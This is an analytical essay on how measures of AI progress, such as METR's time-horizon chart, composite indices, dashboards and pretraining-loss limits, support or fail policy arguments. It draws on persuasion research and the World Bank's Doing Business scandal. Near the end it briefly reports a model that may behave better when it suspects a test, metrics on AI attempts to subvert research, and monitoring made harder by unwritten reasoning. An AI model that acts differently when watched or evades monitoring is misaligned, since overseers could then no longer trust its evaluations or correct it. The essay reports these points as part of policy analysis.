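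This is a reason to show an AI measure next to something that gives it a scale, such as its value a year earlier. METR's chart already does part of this by using hours, which may explain why it appeals to officials. A second indicator in unfamiliar units could add work without making the first easier to judge. However, the aids made officials more responsive to differences without pushing them towards a particular conclusion.

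### Experiments with students and consumers

Psychologists have compared few arguments with many far more directly, but mostly among students and shoppers. In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a compulsory final exam. Some students thought it might start the next year, and others thought it was ten years away.

Students who would not have to sit the examination found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Those who might have to sit it paid attention to quality, so going from three to nine arguments persuaded them more if the arguments were strong and less if they were weak. A long list of weak AI indicators might likewise impress a minister who glances at it but put off an adviser who has to check it.

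Irrelevant facts can also weaken good evidence. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley named this the dilution effect in 1981. In one of their studies, people judged how likely a man was to be a child abuser. Worrying facts about him counted for less when the description also mentioned, for example, that he repaired cars in his spare time. In 1989 Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that people who expected to justify their judgements were more prone to dilution, because they tried to use everything they were given. Officials often have to justify their judgements. But a second measure of AI progress is seldom irrelevant, so the danger is greatest with padding such as counts of news articles about AI.

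Relevant but weaker additions can also hurt, as Kimberlee Weaver, Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz showed in 2012. In what they called the presenter's paradox, people who put an offer together tend to add up the value of its parts, while people who judge it tend to average them. In one experiment, buyers would pay $242 for an iPod with a cover but only $177 if the package also included a free song. Yet 92% of the people in the seller's role chose to include the song.

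The same arithmetic could apply to a policy briefing. If an official rates METR's chart at 9 out of 10 and figures on chatbot users at 5, adding the ratings gives 14 but averaging them gives 7. However, Tobias Krüger, André Mata and Max Ihmels found in 2014 that the paradox depends on whether people can compare the larger package with the smaller one. When they can, they recognise that the larger one contains more. Officials usually see only one version of a briefing, so they can't make that comparison.

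Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson reported in 2014 that a fourth positive claim can make a message less persuasive. They tested short descriptions of a politician and of products such as cereal and shampoo. Impressions improved up to three claims and then worsened, but only when people knew that the source wanted to persuade them. The finding therefore applies better to a lobbyist than to a government statistician. It doesn't justify a limit of three AI indicators, because Shu and Carlson tested bare claims, not evidence that a reader could check.

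### After a rebuttal

A case that persuades officials at first may fail once an opponent replies. In an experiment published in 1953, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis played American high-school students a radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union could not mass-produce atomic bombs for at least five years. One version contained only supporting arguments, and the other also mentioned the opposing ones. At first, the one-sided version moved a net 64% of students towards the programme's view, and the two-sided version moved 69%. Among students who heard a rebuttal a week later, the net figures were 2% and 61%.

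In a 1961 study by William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, supporting arguments alone did little to protect students' beliefs against later counterarguments. The researchers chose beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the benefits of brushing one's teeth, and then attacked them. Without an attack, agreement averaged 12.6 on a 15-point scale. After an attack, it fell to 6.6 among students with no preparation, 7.4 among those who had first received supporting arguments, and 10.3 among those who had first seen objections along with answers to them. McGuire compared the effect of seeing answered objections to inoculation, in which a weak dose of a virus prepares the body for a stronger one.

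In a 2017 experiment with 2,167 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues found the same pattern for climate science. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain vanished if they also saw a misleading petition that claimed thousands of scientists disagreed. A general warning beforehand preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed explanation of the petition's faults preserved nearly two thirds.

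These results favour telling officials about the software tasks, 50% success rate and wide intervals in METR's chart before a critic does. They do not show that adding more charts would give the same protection, and McGuire and Papageorgis's result is a reason to doubt it, since extra indicators are also supporting arguments. But their students already believed the claims they were given arguments for, and the attack did not target a particular piece of evidence.

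Mock trials are a closer parallel to a policy argument that loses its main piece of evidence. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus described a robbery and murder to people acting as jurors. With only circumstantial evidence, 18% voted to convict. With an eyewitness, 72% did, and 68% still did when the defence showed that the witness's eyesight was too poor to have seen the robber's face. Later experiments mostly contradicted the 68% result, finding that jurors do discount a discredited witness.

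If officials discount a discredited chart in the same way, their remaining support should depend on how convincing the other indicators are by themselves, provided officials still trust them. But officials might conclude that anyone who relied on a bad chart probably chose the other indicators badly too. Using more indicators would then protect the argument less than the statistics suggest.

No experiment appears to have tested this with officials. Researchers would need to show some officials METR's chart alone and others the chart with several more indicators, then tell half of each group about a serious error in the chart. Comparing support for the policy before and after officials learned of the error would show whether the extra indicators helped preserve it. A further group shown only the extra indicators would help show whether distrust of the chart had spread to those indicators.

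## Are dashboards and composite indices harder to discredit?

An advocate with several AI indicators can merge them into a composite index or show them side by side on a dashboard. Both formats look safer than a single chart because one bad measurement no longer decides the result. But critics can attack how an index combines its parts, and a dashboard leaves readers to work out what to believe when its indicators disagree. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking combined dozens of measures and was still discontinued, for reasons largely unrelated to the number of measures.

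### How an index turns many numbers into one

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, divides building an index into ten steps. The steps critics can most easily dispute are putting the measures on a common scale, filling gaps in the data and choosing weights.

Nobody can add hours to percentages, so the makers first convert every measure to the same scale, a step called normalisation. One common method gives the lowest value in the data 0 and the highest 100:

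normalised score = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A model's score then depends on which other models are in the data. Suppose three AI models have time horizons of zero, two and four hours, so they score 0, 50 and 100. Adding a fourth model with a horizon of 40 hours changes those scores to 0, 5 and 10. The gap between the second and third models shrinks from 50 points to 5, although neither model has changed.

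Gaps in the data are a bigger problem for AI. Makers of an index can leave out models with missing results or estimate the missing scores from the available ones. Most estimation methods assume that, among otherwise similar models, low scores are no more likely to be missing than high ones. This assumption is doubtful because AI companies can choose not to publish weak results, and according to the handbook, no statistical test can check it. If two companies report scores of 80 and 70 and a third withholds a score of 50, filling the gap with the average of the other two gives an industry average of 75 instead of 67.

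The choice of weights can decide who comes first. In this invented example, all three measures already run from 0 to 100.

| | Software tasks | Research judgement | Office work | Index with equal weights | Index with half the weight on software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 60 | 63.3 | 62.5 |

Equal weights make sense for someone interested in AI's effect on work in general. Someone who fears that AI will speed up AI research has good reason to give software half the weight. Model A leads whenever software has more than 40% of the weight and the other two measures share the rest equally. If a government wanted to apply stricter rules to the most capable model, these two people would disagree about which model that is.

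The handbook recommends recalculating an index with other defensible choices and publishing how much the results change. This answers the charge that the makers hid something, but it weakens the headline claim. In the example, an honest summary would be that either model might be ahead.

Some indices have firmer grounds for their weights. GDP adds up goods and services at market prices, and a large body of economic theory explains why prices are reasonable weights. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, contrasts GDP with what he calls a mashup index, whose makers choose the components and weights freely, limited only by the data they can get. He complains that readers rarely examine the trade-offs in such an index, even when money depends on them. At the time, the World Bank used one to share out cheap loans among poor countries. It gave governance 68% of the weight, and the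 average of three other policy areas 24%. The Epoch Capabilities Index is less arbitrary, because a statistical model calculates how much each benchmark counts, but Epoch still has to decide which benchmarks to include.

Despite these difficulties, an index has the advantage of diluting mistakes, though this also makes them harder to notice. If METR's time horizon were one of ten equally weighted measures and a correction cut its score by 30 points, the index would fall by only three points.

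### The case for a dashboard beside GDP

The best-known argument for dashboards comes from a dispute about GDP, which does not show how a country shares its income or whether it is using up its natural resources. According to the Stiglitz Commission's summary, the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi in February 2008 to set up a commission on the limits of GDP. The commission reported in 2009 and favoured a set of indicators over a single replacement for GDP.

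The commission argued against merging present well-being and sustainability into one number by comparing the result to a meter that added a car's speed to the fuel left in its tank. Such a meter would be useless, because the driver needs to know each separately. The comparison also fits AI. A number that combined what models can do with how many firms use them could stay flat while ability rose sharply and adoption fell, and an official would want to know about both changes.

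The commission still left room for indices. It recommended that statistical offices publish the data people need to build their own summaries of the quality of life, because demand for a single measure was strong. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists* objects that the commission never explained why this demand exists or whether it should. The chairs of a successor group took a firmer position in a 2018 follow-up for the OECD, writing that no single metric would ever measure a country's health well, even if it covered only the economy.

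INSEE, the French statistics office, observed that existing dashboards often had too many indicators of too many kinds, and it read the commission's report as advice to keep fewer and put them in a sensible order. But cutting an indicator is also a form of weighting, because it gives that indicator a weight of zero. So even if a dashboard has no explicit weights to attack, a critic can still ask why it omits the slowest trend.

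*On dashboards and indicators* (2026), from the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), recommends combining the two formats by choosing a summary indicator first and using it to decide what belongs on the dashboard. Since people disagree about what makes a good society, it calls for several such indicators, each with its own dashboard. Although this gives officials more to read, it suits AI, where one official may worry about jobs and another about cyberattacks.

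### How Doing Business became powerful

The World Bank launched Doing Business in 2003 to compare the rules that small and medium-sized firms face. It grew from five indicators in 133 countries to 12 in 190, ten of which counted toward an overall ranking, according to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a review by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group. Each indicator combined smaller measures, such as the time and cost of starting a company. Lawyers, accountants and other experts answered questions about an imaginary standard firm, usually in a country's largest city.

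The Bank did not rank countries overall at first. In 2005 its staff explained that politicians and journalists understood a single rank easily, so it created pressure to reform. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) show how well this worked. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010, and President Putin set a target of 20th place for Russia by 2018, up from 120th in 2011. More than 50 countries had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. Countries with such committees rose about one place for each reform, while the others rose about half a place, which suggests the committees had learned which reforms the ranking rewarded.

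The ranking also affected how the Bank spent its money. The evaluators estimate that 676 Bank projects and 64% of its country strategies drew on the indicators between financial years 2010 and 2020. The Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal* counts $15 billion in loans that used the index as a condition or a measure of success.

Many of the indicators described rules on paper, so they shared a weakness. One study compared the indicators with surveys of firms and found little relation between the official rules and what firms experienced. Some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in high-ranked ones. Averaging ten indicators can't remove an error that affects most of them in the same direction.

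In January 2018 the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that he had lost faith in the Bank's Doing Business ranking. He said that changes in the Bank's method, rather than in Chile's policies, had caused the swings in Chile's rank. He soon withdrew his suggestion of political manipulation, and he resigned the same month. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, thought his conspiracy theory was probably wrong but did not trust the numbers either. They promised to make their case in "one embarrassing chart", so critics could use a single chart to attack even a ranking built from dozens of measures.

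### Three changed data points

Bank staff had altered the data three months before Romer spoke. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the events almost day by day.

In October 2017 the finished report ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking, and the Bank was trying to get more capital from its member countries. After a manager had approved the report for printing, senior staff looked for ways to raise China's position. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled that out for political reasons. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results would have helped other countries as well.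 The team then looked for answers it could plausibly have scored differently and changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. The changes raised China's score by nearly one point out of 100 and returned the country to 78th place.

Machen and colleagues concluded that the pressure came from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from Georgieva and one of her advisers. They found no proof that Kim ordered improper changes. Georgieva denied manipulating data, and the official who oversaw the ranking said she had only asked him to verify China's figures. By the time of the investigation she led the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the case and kept her in office. Whoever was responsible, an earlier review by the Bank's management had found that the Bank's own methodology did not justify the changes.

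In the 2020 edition, staff also raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it overtook Jordan as the most improved country. They withheld credit for some of Azerbaijan's reforms, which lowered its score by nearly two points. On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) closed Doing Business, saying that trust in its research was vital.

The structure of the index made China's score easy to change. The overall score was an average of ten areas, so raising it by almost one point took a combined increase of only about ten points in three of them. Because many countries had similar scores, this small rise moved China up seven places. Averaging protects an index against independent mistakes, but one team compiled all ten areas, and the same managers could pressure that team. When the scandal broke, readers could not tell which other numbers to trust, so the sound parts of the report lost credibility too.

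Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures and routine outside audits, and suggested that the Bank consider releasing the underlying data. A measure can have or lack these protections whether it is a single chart or a ranking with a hundred indicators. METR publishes much of its data, so Nguyen and Fithian could recalculate its horizons without its permission or help.

The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group also drew lessons from the closure. It advised the Bank to combine any set of indicators with other kinds of analysis, and to avoid making better scores an explicit goal of its projects.

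The replacement, Business Ready, scores each country in three categories. The first edition, in 2024, covered 50 economies, and Hungary, Estonia and Singapore each came top in one category, as Lawder reported for Reuters. The World Bank's *General Methodology* promises public data and results that outsiders can reproduce, and supplements the experts' answers with surveys of firms. *Business Ready 2025* extends coverage to 101 economies.

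Some officials still want a single overall rank. In January 2026 the head of the Philippines' anti-red-tape agency announced that his country ranked 53rd out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). If a dashboard's publisher does not supply a summary score, readers may make or borrow their own, with weights the publisher does not control.

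### Who chooses the AI indicators

AI policy already has several collections of indicators. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has a large international panel of experts. In 2025, the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, in which specialists in computing and psychology rate AI on nine human abilities, such as language, vision and problem solving. Each ability has its own five-level scale, and the OECD does not combine the scales. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report with a steering committee from universities and industry, covers topics including benchmark scores, investment and public opinion.

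A fourth collection is still a proposal. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests 14 metrics for how far AI is taking over AI research and whether people can still supervise the work. METR's time horizon would be part of the first metric. Other metrics would track how researchers spend their time, how often AI-written work contains defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert research.

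Broad committees are harder to accuse of picking charts to suit a conclusion, but even one that chooses widely may depend on a few suppliers of data. The *International AI Safety Report* takes its time horizons from METR, so an error in METR's figures would also appear in the report. AI companies would have to supply most of the figures that Chan and colleagues want, much as one team at the World Bank supplied all the figures for Doing Business.

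### When the AI indicators disagree

The AI Index of 2025 shows how a dashboard can support opposing arguments. One of its main findings was that scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Another was that complex reasoning remained a challenge, with the example of a planning benchmark that models still failed. Both findings were fair at the time. An advocate of urgent action could quote the first and an opponent the second without misrepresenting the report.

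A critic can also find a flat line in the OECD's indicators, partly because their five-level scale is coarse. A system can improve a great deal without moving up a level, so the indicators may show no change in a year when METR's horizon doubles several times. The first ratings, which put AI at level 3 for language and level 2 for problem solving, are also old by AI standards. They describe systems from late 2024, so an official who quoted the problem-solving rating in December 2026 would badly underestimate current models.

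The *International AI Safety Report* presents conflicting evidence in prose, describing AI's abilities as uneven and giving no single forecast. This makes it hard to quote as proof of one view, although a determined reader can still quote only one of its two time horizons.

Chan and colleagues deal with disagreement between indicators better, by saying in advance what certain combinations would mean. It would be a reason for concern if companies used AI for more of their high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-made work increased, but either change alone would be ambiguous. Their capital share metric, the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power, shows why a second measure helps. A company that spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on staff has a capital share of 60%. If chips become 50% more expensive, the share rises to 69% even though AI has replaced nobody.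 Data on how researchers spend their time could help to show whether a rise came from chip prices or from AI replacing staff.

Companies could choose which figures to show. Chan and colleagues expect firms to publish strong benchmark results for marketing and perhaps omit weak ones. They recommend that governments build confidential reporting systems for the more sensitive figures, possibly with industry-wide totals. A fixed list of required figures would make selection harder, but outsiders could not check figures that are reported confidentially. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic already has this problem.

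### What a clear number is worth

None of these four collections appears to have decided a law or regulation by itself. The closest case is California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom's office presented as building on a report by state-appointed experts. That report cites the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, among many other sources. The OECD's indicators are new, and the 14 metrics are not yet published regularly. METR's chart has not produced a law either, but the White House and Bernie Sanders could both use its main finding in a single sentence.

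Stanford also publishes a composite, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which ranks countries from 42 indicators. Users can change the weights, which is a good defence against the charge that the weighting is arbitrary. Indian officials have nevertheless promoted their country's third place, which depends on the standard weights, and as with the Philippines, the rank spread more widely than the data behind it.

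Defenders of Doing Business thought its value lay in its single rank. When China led an effort to remove the rankings, the economist Steve Hanke replied that this would destroy the report's credibility and its usefulness as a policy tool. He was probably right that the rank influenced governments, since leaders set targets for it and not for its components. But that influence also gave governments and the Bank's managers a reason to care about a difference of seven places in the ranking.

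A dashboard handles the loss of one measure better than an index does. METR had no reliable values for the best models between May and November 2026. On a dashboard, METR's line would have ended with a note while the others continued. An index would have needed an estimate, or would have treated the highest measurable value as the true one. If three equally weighted measures each rise by ten points a year and one reaches its ceiling, the index rises by less than seven points the next year, so progress appears to slow by a third only because one test can't measure any higher.

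For that reason a short dashboard is the safer format for AI, where tests stop being useful within a year or two. It lacks the single deadline that made METR's chart persuasive, and its durability depends on how independent the organisations behind its indicators are. Five indicators that all rest on METR's tasks or on figures from the same AI company could fail together, as the ten areas of Doing Business did.

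## How can a policy case survive the loss of its best chart?

A good set of indicators protects only the evidence that AI is improving. A policy argument has other premises too, and how much it weakens when critics discredit one indicator depends on how its premises combine to support its conclusion.

When an argument is a chain of premises, every premise has to hold. Suppose an advocate argues that AI is improving fast, that it will keep doing so, that this will bring serious risks, and that a proposed law would reduce them. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the argument is more likely than not to fail.

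If each indicator can support a policy case by itself, only one needs to be sound. Suppose three measures of AI progress each have a 60% chance of being sound and their faults are independent. The chance that at least one is sound is then 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. But measures of AI progress share faults. Suppose instead that there is a 25% chance that one common fault ruins all three, and that otherwise each has an 80% chance of being sound, independently of the others. Each measure still has a 60% chance of being sound, but the chance that at least one is sound drops to 0.75 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 0.74.

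Extra indicators strengthen only the premise they measure. If they raise the first premise from 0.8 to 0.94, the probability that all four premises hold rises from 0.41 to 0.48. Even certainty about AI's progress would raise it only to 0.51, because the other three premises would still be at 0.8. Leaving the first premise at 0.8 and raising each of the others to 0.9 would bring it to 0.58. An advocate who already has METR's chart therefore usually gains more from evidence that long-horizon models cause harm, or that the law would work, than from another trend chart.

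There can also be several independent reasons for the policy itself. A rule that makes AI companies report serious accidents is sensible if AI will soon automate its own development, and also if today's models can help criminals. Bernie Sanders's Senate speech gave separate reasons like these, so most of his case would have held even if METR's chart were wrong.

### Choices that limit the damage

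An advocate can lead with one chart and name other indicators as backups. Fox builds his explainer on METR's chart, but tells readers that critics have questioned its method and that one of its authors has replied. For backups, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted rival curves to four capability metrics, tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the metrics. An honest advocate has to mention the fourth, which opponents will quote. Backups can also agree that progress has accelerated but differ on how much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in Epoch's own index in April 2024, but only a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

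A policy case can also claim only what the weakest reading of the data supports. Thomas Kwa of METR does this by relying only on the long-run slope. He also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate, and that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Such caution is risky when the danger is acting too late. Officials who relied on the seven-month pace in early 2026 would have underestimated the models of that November.

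Publishing data and corrections lets other people repair a chart instead of discarding it, as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's. It can also help competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged this when he published the company's internal training results in November. Where data must stay secret, an author can at least list what is missing. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can then see which conclusions depend on evidence they cannot check.

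Advocates can also say in advance what would count against the trend. Someone who relies on a seven-month doubling time could promise to give it up if later results fit a 12-month doubling time better. One year is too short for this test, because the best time horizon would grow 3.3-fold at the faster pace and twofold at the slower one, and METR's estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. After two years, the growth would be 10.8-fold or fourfold, which would be easier to tell apart. The promise also needs a rule for missing data, such as the gap in METR's results in 2026. The risk is that an advocate could have to abandon a true claim because of one unlucky measurement.

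Before policymakers tie a policy to a measure, they can check which past models would have triggered the policy and which dangerous ones it would have missed. This check takes little work, but hindsight can make the measure look more reliable than it is. It is easy to find a limit that sorts old models correctly, but that limit may fail on the next generation if those models improve in a new way, as reasoning models did in 2024.

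### A sensitivity test

A sensitivity test changes a disputed number to see which recommendations change with it. Suppose the best models start with a time horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's 228-task suite could measure reliably, and officials want a law in force before the models reach 167 hours, a working month. The horizon would have to double log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, times.

The doubling time could be 3.6 months, as in METR's November update, or seven months, as in the long-run trend. It could also be 12 months if progress slows markedly. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast that followed METR's January update, put growth at the fastest of these rates but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

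The table compares these cases with a law that takes 18 months to come into effect.

| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Law begun now | Law begun in a year | Law begun now, if models start at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 6 months late | 18 months late | 11 months late |
| 7 months | 24 months | 6 months early | 6 months late | 4 months late |
| 12 months | 41 months | 23 months early | 11 months early | 7 months early |

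If the starting level is 16 hours, the law is on time if the doubling time is longer than 5.3 months. If it is 40 hours, the level in METR's November update, the doubling time has to be longer than 8.7 months. In such a short forecast, the level of the line matters as well as its slope. A twofold error in the level hardly affects a forecast for 2035, but here it can determine whether the law comes in time.

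The law may also take longer than eighteen months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If the law takes three years, then even with a starting point of 16 hours, it arrives late in the first two cases and only five months early in the third.

Some recommendations hold in all three cases. Work on the law should begin now, because a year's delay makes it late in two of them, while starting early does little harm if progress is slow. Quick, reversible steps, such as reporting rules and outside evaluators inside AI companies, are also worth taking, because they partly cover the months before the law applies if progress is fast and produce data for improving the law if it is slow. The law's strictest duties should start at a measured level of capability instead of on a fixed date,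 so that they apply at once in the fast case and only after more than three years in the slow one.

A fixed deadline does worse, because a halt timed for 12 months from now would suit the fast case but come more than two years early in the slow one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wants a pause as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. If he is right, his case hardly depends on whether models reach 167 hours in one year or in three. His critics have to dispute how hard the safety problem is, which METR's chart cannot settle.

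The 167-hour mark is a guess at when models become dangerous. Kwa pointed out in January that every task in METR's suite was self-contained, whereas most month-long jobs involve working with other people, so it is unclear what a model with a one-month horizon could do in practice.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

A rule that imposes duties once an AI system reaches a measured capability doesn't need a forecast of when that will happen. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, said in a call for research proposals that such rules suit people with very different expectations of AI progress. It added that the rules require accurate tests, and that existing tests were not on track to fill this role.

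AI companies have already written rules of this kind for themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers name dangerous capabilities in advance and link test results to decisions about training or release. One possible test compares novices' success rates at simulating key steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. A result like that supports the inference from capability to harm, which METR's chart leaves open.

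In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a much more general measure. Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its pretraining loss shows how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first piece of text that actually came next, and so on for all N pieces. Perplexity is e^loss, and lower values of both are better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

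Pachocki suggested that companies agree on "common limits" based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His proposal therefore does not formally depend on one metric, though perplexity is at its centre. Perplexity is useful because it summarises broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than a benchmark, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

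Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself, partly because it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of Kaplan's paper by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives these figures for OpenAI's models. The last column gives their scores on Anthropic's index, AECI.

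| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, even though their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Loss can also overstate progress. 机器之心 cites a METR analysis from 24 November, which found that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026 without a comparable speed-up in the ECI.

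Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is, for example by changing the final stage of pretraining or training the model with a different objective, without weakening the finished product. Customers do not pay for low loss, but to lower a score on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives a probability of zero to every Z in the test text. They think auditors would catch anything so crude but might struggle with subtler tricks.

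Kaplan still worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks is more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak, as Kaplan admits. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test, so it may simply have behaved better when it suspected one. He also concedes that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

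### Combining several triggers

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a general capability index such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and the share of that research that involves people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* overlaps with this list, with public figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance scores.

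A rule that uses several measures has to specify how they combine. Suppose a rule sets limits at a loss of 0.89 and an AECI of 140. It applies to o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 if crossing either limit triggers the duty, but to none of them if a model has to cross both.

A rule can take effect when any one of several tests is positive, or only when all of them are. If three independent tests each catch a dangerous model 60% of the time, requiring one positive result catches 94% of such models, while requiring all three catches 22%. A company can also escape the stricter rule by gaming just one test. But if each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, requiring all three cuts the share wrongly flagged from 27% to 0.1%. This favours acting on any single positive result when the duty is light, such as a further inspection, and requiring more tests to agree before imposing a burdensome one, such as a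 halt to training.

The measures in Kaplan's proposal have different weaknesses, so the proposal would survive the loss of one. A bigger problem is that the regulated companies would produce nearly all the data. To address this, Kaplan would rely on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They could check the figures and test unreleased models.

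### Amodei's outline for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation in five parts, which *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises. Only two parts depend directly on measuring a model's capability. The other three would require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, let government or licensed testers block training or release, and place evaluators inside the companies. These three could operate even if every benchmark saturated, although the law would still need some way to decide which companies are near the frontier.

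The other two parts need a measure of capability. One is a waiting period before a company may use a "significantly more capable" model to improve the next one, which Amodei would set at 60 to 90 days. The other blocks models above certain capability thresholds if safety and security have not kept up. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is about an eighth of one doubling.

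Anthropic's own figures show how much the choice of measure could matter. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AECI rose by 4.7 points while the loss barely moved, from 0.250 to 0.248. Between Fable 5.1 and an internal model from August, AECI rose by only 1.2 points while the loss fell to 0.238. The first step was therefore the significant advance if measured by AECI, but the second was if measured by the loss. A law that leaves "significantly" undefined lets the company choose which measure to use, though a law that names only one may miss half of the important steps.

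Some researchers would avoid measuring capability altogether. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power each company can use to make models more capable, with auditors verifying how the power is used. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by a year. Benchmark saturation would not undermine such a rule, but the rule depends just as heavily on one number, the share of computing power that counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting everything a company does would be simple and hard to evade, but would leave the company no spare capacity for safety research. Exempting some work, however, gives companies a reason to relabel other work as exempt.

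### The advantage of a simple case

Advocates may object that careful cases built on several indicators lose to simple ones. Witkin, one of the chart's harshest critics, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. A table of four metrics with different doubling times would hardly have spread as far.

The argument over pretraining loss supports the objection. Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests, but Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that it had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Pachocki had offered one number, which had known flaws but which people could discuss at once. Twelve days after Pachocki published OpenAI's curve, Anthropic published its own, along with its fuller proposal. Larsen and colleagues would accept even a simple perplexity limit for a similar reason.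 They expect an imperfect first standard to slow development somewhat and give companies and auditors something to amend.

A simple claim clearly helps in getting attention and starting negotiations, but it can still have several supports. Lumsdaine and Janis's radio experiment also suggests that admitting a weakness does not have to make a claim less persuasive. An advocate can tell a minister that the length of software task AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, explain that "complete" here means succeeding half the time, and leave the supporting evidence with the minister's staff. The text of a law needs more than that, because companies will have years to look for ways around any single number.
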